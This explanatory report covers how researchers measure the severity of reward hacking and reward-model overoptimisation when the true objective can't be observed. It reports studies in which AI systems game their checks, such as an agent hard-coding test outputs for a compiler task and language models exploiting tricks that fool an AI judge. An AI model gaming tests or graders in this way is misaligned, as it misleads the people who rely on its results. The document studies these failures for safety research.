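# Measuring the severity of proxy failure when the true objective cannot be observed

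## What severity means when the target cannot be measured

Proxy failure happens when a system does well on the quantity people measure (the *proxy*) but does worse, or no better, at what they wanted from it (the *target*). For example, a school wants its pupils to understand chemistry, and it measures this with an exam. People choose a proxy because it usually moves with the target. Problems start when a person or a training procedure strongly optimizes the proxy, because there are nearly always ways to raise it that do nothing for the target.

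Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". "Target" there means whatever people aim at, which this report calls the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student whose marks follow her knowledge until the incentive to do well is strong enough to make her cheat, which raises her marks and teaches her nothing.

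Goodhart's law describes the direction of a proxy failure but not its severity, which is how much worse things got. Severity is hard to judge when nobody can measure the target, because any answer then depends on a comparison with some other measurement that may have faults of its own.

### Reward models as proxies

Many of the AI cases come from one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the system produces some behaviour, the behaviour is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ideally, a careful person would score every answer a chatbot produces in training, but there are far too many answers for that. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains that people need to check carefully to judge qualities such as how helpful or accurate a response is. It therefore trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what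 people would prefer, and trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, set out the usual recipe. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives every answer x a single number r(x), and its training adjusts those numbers until differences between them predict the raters' choices:

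probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chatbot's own training then looks for the behaviour with the highest value of

average r − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from where it began, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its predictions get worse on answers unlike those.

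The first formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every possible answer leaves the predictions unchanged, so a reward-model score of 80 means nothing by itself. Subtracting another measurement from it makes sense only after both are on a common scale.

### Costly, delayed and contested targets

The simplest reason for not measuring a target is cost. An expert could read a whole answer, check its claims and give a verdict, but researchers can afford this for only a few hundred answers, not millions. They can at least use those few hundred verdicts to check a cheaper measurement.

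Other targets lie in the future. Whether a drug lengthens lives, or whether software is still easy to maintain in three years, will have a definite answer, but not by the time somebody has to decide. Spending more money does little to solve this. A researcher who cannot wait has to use an earlier outcome, which is another proxy.

The hardest targets are those on which people disagree. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a reward function for a self-driving car. It would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic laws, several of which are hard to measure, and a commuter and a pedestrian would weigh them differently. Wang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback has this problem throughout, because it reduces many people's differing values to one number. Each defensible weighting gives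 its own true value, so anyone who states that the car falls 17 points short has already chosen a weighting.

A chatbot's helpfulness is expensive to measure and takes time to show, and people disagree about what counts as helpful. OpenAI acknowledges that even human preferences can fail to capture what matters, but sets the issue aside to keep its analysis simple. Most researchers similarly choose a *reference measure*, a measurement that played no part in the optimisation, and treat it as the best available stand-in for the target.

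### Five quantities that go by the name of severity

An older way of describing proxy failure is yes-or-no. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round, where a policy is a complete rule for how to act. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning, whose proxy counts only the attic. This proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is truly worth 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is truly worth 2. The paper also proves that, once policies may include random choices, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that do not distinguish between policies at all. Practically every useful proxy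 is therefore hackable, so knowing that a proxy is hackable does not show whether its failure would be minor or disastrous. Telling these apart requires a quantity, and researchers use at least five.

A made-up example shows how much they can differ. A system scores 50 out of 100 on the proxy before optimisation and 80 afterwards. On a reference measure with the same scale, it starts at 50, climbs to 62 partway through, and ends at 58. The best system achievable with the same means would score 75 on the reference.

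| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap: proxy minus reference | 80 − 58 | 22 points |
| Transferred share: the part of the proxy's gain that also appears on the reference | (58 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) | 27% |
| Decline from peak: the fall from the reference's highest value | 62 − 58 | 4 points |
| Regret: the shortfall from the best attainable system | 75 − 58 | 17 points, if the reference stands for the target |
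| Share of outputs that exploit a flaw | a count of single outputs | not fixed by these averages |

The system is the same in every row, and it did improve on the reference. Someone could truthfully quote the 4 to play the failure down or the 22 to criticize the system.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) use the **measured gap** for AI agents that write software. Each of their 30 tasks has visible tests, which check features one at a time, and held-out tests, which combine the same features. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates. On one task, writing a C compiler, an agent stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a lookup table and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept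 the lookup table because it compared candidates only on the visible tests. The gaps of 97 and 10 points correctly rank the lookup table as worse than the real compiler. However, a program that does not work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero, so the gap is of little use without the held-out pass rate. A large gap can also arise without trickery. On a database task, agents often wrote a separate routine for each feature and never joined them up, which passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues do not count this as deliberate.

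(Readers who go to the literature should check the sign. Wang and colleagues subtract the proxy from the true objective, so a failure that is positive here is negative there.)

**Transferred share.** *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system whose developers automatically revised its prompt to score better with an AI judge, a language model that grades outputs. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The transferred share, which is the reference gain divided by the proxy gain, is therefore zero. Zero needs no common scale, because no gain is zero in any unit. Any other value, such as 27%, is meaningful only if a point on the proxy and a point on the reference are worth the same. The share is also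 erratic when the proxy has barely risen, because the divisor is then close to zero.

**Decline from peak** is the natural figure for overoptimisation, where the proxy keeps rising while the reference starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues measured it in small simulated worlds for which they had written the true reward. They rescaled each reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, trained on a distorted copy, and compared the final true reward with its highest value during training. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. (Their formula, final minus peak, gives negative numbers for drops, but they report them as positive.) They also tried four other formulas and found all five strongly correlated, but this is only limited reassurance because all five describe the same rise and fall. If the reference in the made-up example had risen to 58 and stayed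 there, the decline would be zero but the measured gap would still be 22. A researcher who measures only before and after training also cannot detect a peak.

**Regret** is the figure one would want for most decisions, because it measures what was lost by the choice of system. Researchers can least often compute it, because they would have to know the 75. Karwowski and colleagues prove an upper limit for one idealised training procedure. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and scale both rewards to length one. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most D − d × cos θ, where D is the greatest distance between any two policies, d is the distance that training has covered, and θ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward. D is all the reward there could be to gain, and d × cos θ is the part that training must already have gained. Using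 the limit requires knowing θ, or at least how large it could be, and researchers can only guess this when the target cannot be measured.

One measure of severity is the share of outputs that exploit a flaw. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Every ten steps, they took 200 answers and counted those that consisted of a known trick (such as a lone opening brace or just the words "Thought process:"), were wrong according to a separate checker, and got past the judge. If the scores in the made-up example are pass rates over 100 outputs, at least 22 outputs pass the proxy and fail the reference. If the reference also passes six outputs that the proxy rejected, the number is 28. Some of those will be ordinary grading errors, and only someone who looks at the outputs can tell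 them from exploits.

A share of this kind measures how often a proxy fails, but not by how much. In an earlier study of code for graphics processors, which Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix, GPT-5.1-Codex produced speed-ups that vanished in realistic use on 70.5% of tasks, compared with 84.0% for Claude-Opus-4.5. But GPT-5.1-Codex had the larger average gap, at 0.96 times the original code's performance compared with 0.70 for Claude-Opus-4.5. The margins of error on the two gaps overlap, so the reversal is uncertain, but a model could plausibly fail less often and by more. When shares are small, the same change can also look very different depending on how it is presented. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, closing off loopholes in the environment cut the exploit rate from about 6.5% to about 0.8%, which can be reported as a fall of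 5.7 percentage points or of 87.7%.

Severity has many meanings in use, and *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, does not pool results across incompatible outcomes into one figure.

### The part of the gap that no study observes

All of this took the reference at its word. The following identity does not:

proxy − target = (proxy − reference) + (reference − target)

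The reference cancels, so the real gap is the sum of the *measured gap*, which a study reports, and the *residual error*, which no study can observe because that would mean measuring the target. Suppose the true value in the example is 53, while the reference reads 58. The residual error is then 5 and the real gap is 22 + 5 = 27 points, but the data would look the same as if the true value were 58. The other figures change too. If the system truly started at 50, its real gain was 3 points out of 30, and the transferred share is 10% instead of 27%. If the best attainable system is truly worth 75, the regret is 22 instead of 17.

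One should expect a positive residual error when the reference shares the proxy's weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that an AI system had built under human supervision, with a standard collection of more than 900 C programs as its yardstick. The compiler passed 97.8% of their visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from held-out tests containing invalid programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The standard collection never checks whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. On held-out tests that combine features in valid programs, the compiler passed more than 97%. If the reference had consisted only of those tests, the gap would have been under one point, even though the compiler would have had the same fault.

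Adding more evaluators of the same kind does not solve this problem. As Wahi notes, a panel of AI judges can share a bias toward long answers or familiar phrasing, and the judges will then agree with each other even when the outputs are bad. In the extreme case, the reference makes every mistake that the proxy makes, so the measured gap is zero and the residual error contains the whole failure.

The reference's error can also make the failure look worse than it is. Suppose the true value in the example is 64 and the reference is still at 58 because it marks some good outputs as bad. The residual error is then −6, and the measured gap is 22 points when the real gap is 16. The checker that Lyu and colleagues used is strict in this way. When they compared it with a blind hand audit of 200 answers, it agreed on 195 and wrongly rejected the other five, which were correct but did not put the result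 in the required box. This does little harm in their case, because agreement is 99.7% when weighted by how common each kind of answer was, and a correct answer without a box would count as an exploit only if it also matched one of the known tricks. A study that simply subtracted the checker's pass rate from the judge's would not have the protection of that second condition.

Hand audits like that one are almost the only evidence on the size of the residual error, and they exist only where the target is costly to measure, rather than delayed or contested. Wahi calls the true reward "an idealization" and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as an oracle, which seems a minimum requirement.

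### Gaps that were there before optimisation

A gap of 22 points at the end of training does not show that training produced it. Consider a proxy that overstates the value of every output by exactly 10 points. The measured gap is 10 from the first day, and yet the proxy ranks all outputs perfectly, so one can optimise it as hard as one likes without harm to the target. Wahi uses a constant offset like this to show that a badly calibrated score and an exploitable score are different things, and proposes reporting the change in the gap:

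gap caused by optimisation = gap after − gap before

In the worked example both scores began at 50, so the whole 22-point gap appeared during optimisation. If the reference had begun at 40 and still ended at 58, 10 of those points would have existed beforehand and optimisation would have added only 12. The final scores of 80 and 58 are the same in both cases, so the calculation also needs a *baseline*, meaning the proxy and reference scores for the same system before anyone optimised it. The growth of the gap equals the proxy's gain times one minus the transferred share. That is 30 × (1 − 8/30) = 22 when both scores start at 50, and 30 × (1 − 18/30) = 12 when the reference starts at 40.

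A baseline also cancels constant error in the reference. If the reference overstates the target by 5 points both before and after optimisation, subtraction removes the error, and the change in the measured gap is the true change. Subtraction does not remove error that grows during optimisation, which is the likely kind. Optimisation moves a system towards outputs that evaluators like, so a reference evaluator with the same tastes will overstate the target by more as those outputs become more common.

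Lyu and colleagues count a trick as exploited only when its share of outputs is at least 5 percentage points above the level before training at two evaluations in a row. This baseline keeps the judge's initial errors from counting against the training. Their control runs complicate the claim that optimisation caused the gap, because optimisation enlarged it only in a model that already produced the tricks now and then. The tricks were so rare in the original model (19 in 174,760 answers) that the researchers had to plant them with preliminary training, and in runs without the planting no trick took hold within 300 steps.

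Laidlaw and colleagues go further and make the baseline part of the definition of reward hacking. They require that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, and that optimising the proxy leave the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as everyone drives like an ordinary human driver, but the correlation fails once training pushes for speed alone. The correlation requirement excludes silly cases, such as a "proxy" that is just the target with its sign reversed. The second requirement is strict enough to exclude the worked example too, whatever one makes of the 22 points, because the system rose from 50 to 58 on the reference, if the reference is right.

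## A reward model standing in for human raters

To see how a reward model fails under optimisation, researchers would ideally have people rate a chatbot's answers at many points during training and compare the ratings with the reward model's scores. This would be expensive, because the differences between neighbouring points are small and detecting them takes a great many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by using a second reward model instead of people. Their OpenAI language models are long obsolete, but researchers were still copying the design in September 2026.

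### The synthetic experiment

In place of human raters, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and treated its scores as the truth. OpenAI had trained it for InstructGPT, an early model that follows written instructions. Such a stand-in is usually called a *gold reward model*.

A language model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marks the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred. The researchers hold out 10% of these comparisons for checking and use the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimise a policy, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, against one of the proxies and score the results with the gold model.

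They optimise in two ways. Best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt from the unchanged language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model.

The gold model both labels the training pairs and scores the results, so the researchers can check any number of answers at any point. The experiment's target is the gold score, so it has no residual error relative to that target. Measuring failure against what people want would also require accounting for the difference between the gold model's preferences and people's, and the experiment contains no data on that difference.

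### Putting the scores on one scale

Reward-model scores have no fixed zero, so Gao and colleagues start every curve at 0 by subtracting each model's average score for the starting policy. They also divide the gold scores by their standard deviation.

The proxies' scores also need rescaling, because the training labels record only which of two answers the gold model scored higher, not by how much. A proxy can learn the right order from such labels and still spread its scores too widely or too narrowly. The researchers therefore stretch or shrink each proxy's scores until the preference probabilities they imply fit the gold model's as closely as possible on a separate set of comparisons. This does not affect best-of-n, because it does not change which answer scores highest.

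Both scores start at zero, so any gap measured later arose during optimisation. The size of the gap still depends on the proxy's scale. If the proxy score is 2.0 and the gold score is 1.0, the gap is 1.0, but multiplying the proxy scores by 1.5 would raise the proxy score to 3.0 and the gap to 2.0. The decline from peak would stay the same because it uses only gold scores.

### The two fitted laws

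As optimisation proceeds, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues found a formula for the gold score under each optimisation method. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence, to measure how far the policy has moved, because KL behaves like a squared distance. Each formula has two coefficients, a and b, which are fitted to the data and differ between methods and proxies. Roughly, a is the early gain per unit of distance, and b is how quickly that gain shrinks.

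Each peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the gold score d(a − b·d) has slope a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). Putting this back into the formula gives a height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the gold score d(a − b·log d) has slope a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. At that point the bracket a − b·log d equals b, so the height is b times d. (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score under best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

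The last three rows of the table use made-up coefficients, chosen so that both peaks have the same height.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |
| Example coefficients | a = 1, b = 0.25 | a = 0.405, b = 0.135 |
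| Peak in the example | 1.00 at 4 nats | 1.00 at 55 nats |
| Whole gain gone in the example | 16 nats | 403 nats |

Suppose best-of-n in this example continues to 10 nats, where d is 3.16. The gold score is then 3.16 × (1 − 0.25 × 3.16) = 0.66, which is 0.34 below its peak. If the proxy score is 2.4 at that point, the measured gap is 1.74 and the transferred share is 28%. The synthetic setup also makes it possible to calculate regret, because the gold model can score all n answers. Regret is the highest gold score among them minus the gold score of the answer the proxy chose.

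Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and its predictions matched a later experiment that went up to n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. It extrapolated well from smaller to larger distances, but they had already seen the data when they chose it. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the revised formula predicted the later part of the curves substantially worse.

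They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. A straight line in d looks about right but extrapolates badly. The laws can therefore forecast where the gold score will peak and how far it will fall, but not the measured gap, which depends on both scores.

### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation

For best-of-n, nobody has to estimate the KL divergence, because it follows from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

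The formula comes from ranking every answer the model might give by its proxy score, with an answer's position u running from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single random answer is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. The best of n lies below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ, so its position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. KL is the average of the logarithm of that density over the chosen answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, as long as no two answers tie.

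The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1 it is zero, because there is only one answer to choose from. It is 5.9 nats with n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats with n = 60,000, so sampling sixty times as many answers adds only about four nats. In the example, the best-of-n peak at 4 nats corresponds to about 147 answers, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million.

This formula does not depend on the proxy's quality. If someone scored answers by an arbitrary code computed from their letters, best-of-60,000 would still move the model by 10 nats without improving it. Gao and colleagues make the more general point that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot and add little KL.

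They warn against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to fall from it. In the example, 10 nats is well past the peak for best-of-n but well short of it for reinforcement learning, so two systems that both moved 10 nats were not necessarily under equal optimization pressure. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores early on and later reached a higher gold score.

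A proxy that works well for one optimization method may not work well for another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate model in reinforcement learning. Much of the later evidence comes from best-of-n alone, because it takes less compute.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the usual KL penalty, which might be expected to reduce overoptimisation, acted like stopping early. The gold score at any given KL was the same with and without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the penalty made the measured gap larger. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

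### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies failed less severely. The coefficients change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold the coefficient *a* fixed across all proxy sizes and let only *b* fall as the proxies grew. A smaller *b* moves the peak further out and makes it higher, so they could predict the peak for each proxy size.

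More training data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which would give a prediction error (the average negative log probability of the correct label) of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the error to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The coefficients did not follow a simple pattern as the data grew, and how they depend on the amount of data remained an open question until 2026.

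The size of the policy had little effect on overoptimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position and gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the measured gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their laws may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy, which theirs were not.

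They also suspected that two proxies with the same prediction error would be equally robust, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. If this held in general, a quick test of prediction error before training would predict severity. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) later reported that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies. Accuracy and prediction error are different quantities, so this does not refute the suspicion, but it makes it less likely that a single measurement before training will be enough to predict severity.

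### Why the gold score falls

The simplest account of a proxy's error is random noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Picking answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances:

expected gold gain = proxy gain × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

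The fraction on the right is the transferred share, which stays at 50% under any amount of optimisation if the variances are equal. With this kind of noise, the gap grows without limit but the gold score never falls. The gold scores in the experiments did fall, so such noise cannot be the whole explanation.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. They think ordinary noise lowers a, while unfamiliar answers account for most of b.

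Noise alone can also do it, if very large errors are common enough. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, assume that the true reward has an upper and a lower limit and work out what an extremely high proxy score implies about it:

- With normally distributed errors, the chosen answer approaches the best possible one as n grows.
- With Laplace errors, for which extreme values are more common, the gain levels off.
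- With heavy-tailed errors, for which they are more common still, an extreme score is nearly always an extreme error, and the chosen answer ends up no better on average than a random one.

If errors are largest for the worst answers, even normally distributed noise can push best-of-n below random choice.

None of these limits matches the best-of-n law, under which the gold score keeps falling without bound. The law cannot hold indefinitely, because the score cannot drop below that of the worst answer the policy can give. Gao and colleagues tested the law only up to 10 nats, so a severity figure extrapolated far beyond that would have little support.

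### Errors of the gold model

So far the gold score has counted as the truth, but one prompt from the original paper gives a reason to doubt it. The prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, and the usual answer is a sponge. Using a proxy with 12 million parameters, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes letting water in and damaging vehicles, which scored 0.55. The gold score therefore rose by 0.07 between n = 10 and n = 30,000, although most people would say that the answer got worse. This is only one prompt, included in the paper just to illustrate that single questions are noisier than averages, but it is a clear case of residual error growing with optimisation.

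Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, such as when raters choose an answer that only appears to be right. They also warn that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. The proxies and the gold model all use the GPT-3 architecture, so they may well share weaknesses.

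The common remedy is to make the gold model much larger than the proxies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully, just as a large gold model is too complex for a small proxy to capture fully. The size difference imitates one source of real failure, the proxy's inability to represent everything the raters care about, but it does not make the gold model's mistakes independent of the proxy's.

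The synthetic setup could understate or overstate proxy failure. Weaknesses shared by the proxy and the gold model make the measured gap too small, but a tiny proxy may fail more badly against the gold model than a full-sized reward model would against human raters.

### Curves from human raters

The same rise and fall had already appeared with human raters, so it is not an artefact of the synthetic setup. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, optimised them against a reward model to different degrees, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after heavy optimisation, although the reward model predicted that approval would keep rising.

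This supports the direction of Gao and colleagues' result and the existence of a peak, but not the particular formulas, because human ratings are so expensive that such a curve has only a few points, and many different falling curves would fit them. The human data also do not show that the peak would fall in the same place under human ratings as under a gold model, which anyone deciding when to stop training would need to know.

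AlpacaFarm, a simulator that Dubois, Li and colleagues published in 2023, came closer to a direct test. They prompted large language models to act as annotators, then ran the same training methods once with human comparisons and once with simulated ones. With human comparisons, performance rose and then fell. The same pattern appeared in the simulation when they used a varied set of annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Performance did not fall when a single GPT-4 annotator gave consistent labels.

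A simulated rater can therefore agree with people about which answers are good and still give the wrong estimate of severity, because it is too consistent. Gao and colleagues' gold model was also perfectly consistent. They had tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, to mimic inconsistent people, but dropped this because the results were noisier. Gold scores fell even with consistent labels, so overoptimisation does not require inconsistent ones. The difference from AlpacaFarm is probably that most of their proxies were much smaller than the gold model. Still, if inconsistent labels make overoptimisation worse, as the AlpacaFarm comparison suggests, curves from consistent labels will tend to understate how soon or how far people's approval would drop.

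### Replacing the gold model with known answers

Mathematics problems allow another check, since an answer is either correct or not. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), a different work from the 2024 one with a similar title, measured the severity of proxy failure for 14 published reward models twice, once against a gold reward model and once against correctness. Kim, Kang and colleagues generated 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems and used each reward model to choose among them.

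They put severity into a single number, γ. They fit the best-of-n formula to the proxy scores and to the reference scores, and then calculate

γ = area between the two curves / area under the reference curve

If the reference curve is d(1 − 0.25d), as in the earlier example, and the proxy's curve is d(1 − 0.05d), then γ is 0.55 up to n = 1,024, or 5.93 nats. Over that range, the reference score falls by only about 0.05 from its peak. Kim and colleagues call γ the "degree of overoptimization", but it measures the gap between the proxy and reference scores, averaged over the course of optimisation and divided by the average reference score.

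The two versions of γ behaved similarly. Kim and colleagues tried 16 ways of building a benchmark for reward models and checked how well the results of each predicted γ. One design that used several right and wrong answers from different models explained 88% of the variation in γ when it was measured with the gold model and 94% when it was measured with correctness. A design that paired human solutions with the output of a single model explained 1.5% and 3.2%, respectively. Either version of γ would have led to much the same conclusion about which benchmark to choose.

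This is reassuring about gold models, with one large reservation. Kim and colleagues picked the gold model that performed best when choosing among 64 answers, and they could measure that performance only because they had the correct answers. Researchers can't select a gold model this way when the target is unobservable.

They also found that γ predicted how well models did after optimisation, explaining more than 70% of the variation for reinforcement learning, while existing benchmarks were weak predictors. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.87 between its scores and best-of-n results, which explains about 76% of the variation, so the weakness lay partly in the older benchmarks. Measuring γ directly takes over 500,000 generated answers per reward model. A benchmark can estimate it with less computation, but the benchmark that tracks γ best is not the one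 that predicts performance best. One design had a correlation of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with the results of reinforcement learning, while another had a correlation of 0.83 with those results. Kim and colleagues conclude that γ should be a tool and not a goal, since Goodhart's law applies to γ as well.

Gui and colleagues also scored best-of-n against checkable correctness, and found less overoptimisation than the synthetic curves suggested. They used public collections of answers covering five tasks, four language models and a range of reward models. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test on two sets of mathematics problems with up to 256 answers each, none of four reward models showed a statistically supported decline when given both the question and the answer. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answers, accuracy on the harder set peaked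 at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The failure disappeared when the question was replaced with a placeholder instead of removed, so the unusual input format seems to have mattered more than the missing information.

These results cover a modest amount of optimisation. The public collections have 32 answers per prompt, which is 2.5 nats, and 256 answers come to 4.5 nats. The best-of-n example above peaks at 4 nats, so a test with 32 answers would have shown only improvement. Gui and colleagues give the general rule that the result of a test with n answers depends almost entirely on the proxy's behaviour in the top 1/n of answers. If the proxy goes wrong only for the top 0.01%, choosing among 100 answers can change the average true reward by at most 1% of its range, while choosing among 10,000 could lower it drastically. They advise never extrapolating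 a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested. Observing a decline is therefore much stronger evidence about the proxy than observing none.

### Repeated rounds of training

Companies rarely train one reward model and optimise against it forever. They collect new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. From their law for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues worked out what this might achieve. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total is

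gold score = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The gain over a single round is b·d·log k. With the example coefficients, and at the distance where the single-round gold score peaks, two rounds would raise that score from 1.00 to 1.69 and four rounds would raise it to 2.38.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran the experiment over four rounds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxies 70 million or 160 million. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round but did not close, and most of the improvement came by the third round. The gold score fell below its starting value after about 200 nats in the first round but stayed above it in the fourth.

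The formula assumes that each round starts where the last one stopped, but continuing this way proved unreliable. In Wolf and colleagues' runs, policies that continued from the previous round often never recovered from earlier overoptimisation, and one such group's average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The most reliable procedure was to restart from the original policy each round and train the new reward model on all the preferences collected so far.

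They also tested ensembles, which combine several reward models in the hope that an answer that exploits one will not exploit the others. When the proxies had 70 million parameters, averaging the reward models from all the rounds gave no significant advantage over using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging worked better, as did taking the lowest score from any model, and both came close to the results of pooling all the data. The larger models may have had fewer mistakes in common.

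For severity, their main contribution is a different comparison. Average scores can hide a disagreement about the very best answers, and those are the answers that training pursues. Wolf and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of scores. They first rescale each reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1, and then calculate the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a standard statistical measure of how different two sets of numbers are:

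MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(p, g)

Here p and p′ are two different proxy scores, g and g′ are two different gold scores, and k measures similarity, from 1 for identical scores down to 0 for scores far apart. If the two reward models' scores have the same distribution, scores are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is about zero. In every round of the experiments, the discrepancy first shrank and then grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point. This happened fastest in the first round. The continuing divergence was not visible in the averages alone.

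The measure can also miss proxy failure because it compares the two sets of scores without pairing them by answer. Suppose three answers have gold scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the proxy scores them 1, 0 and −1. The proxy ranks them in reverse, but the two distributions are identical because they contain the same numbers. The rescaling also removes any difference in average score, which is what the gap measures. A low discrepancy is therefore reassuring only if the gap is also small and there is evidence that the two models rank answers similarly.

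### How much the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the question that the original paper had left open, which is how the achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They begin with a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Given M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no method of any kind can gain more than

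σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the most one can hope for is to pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

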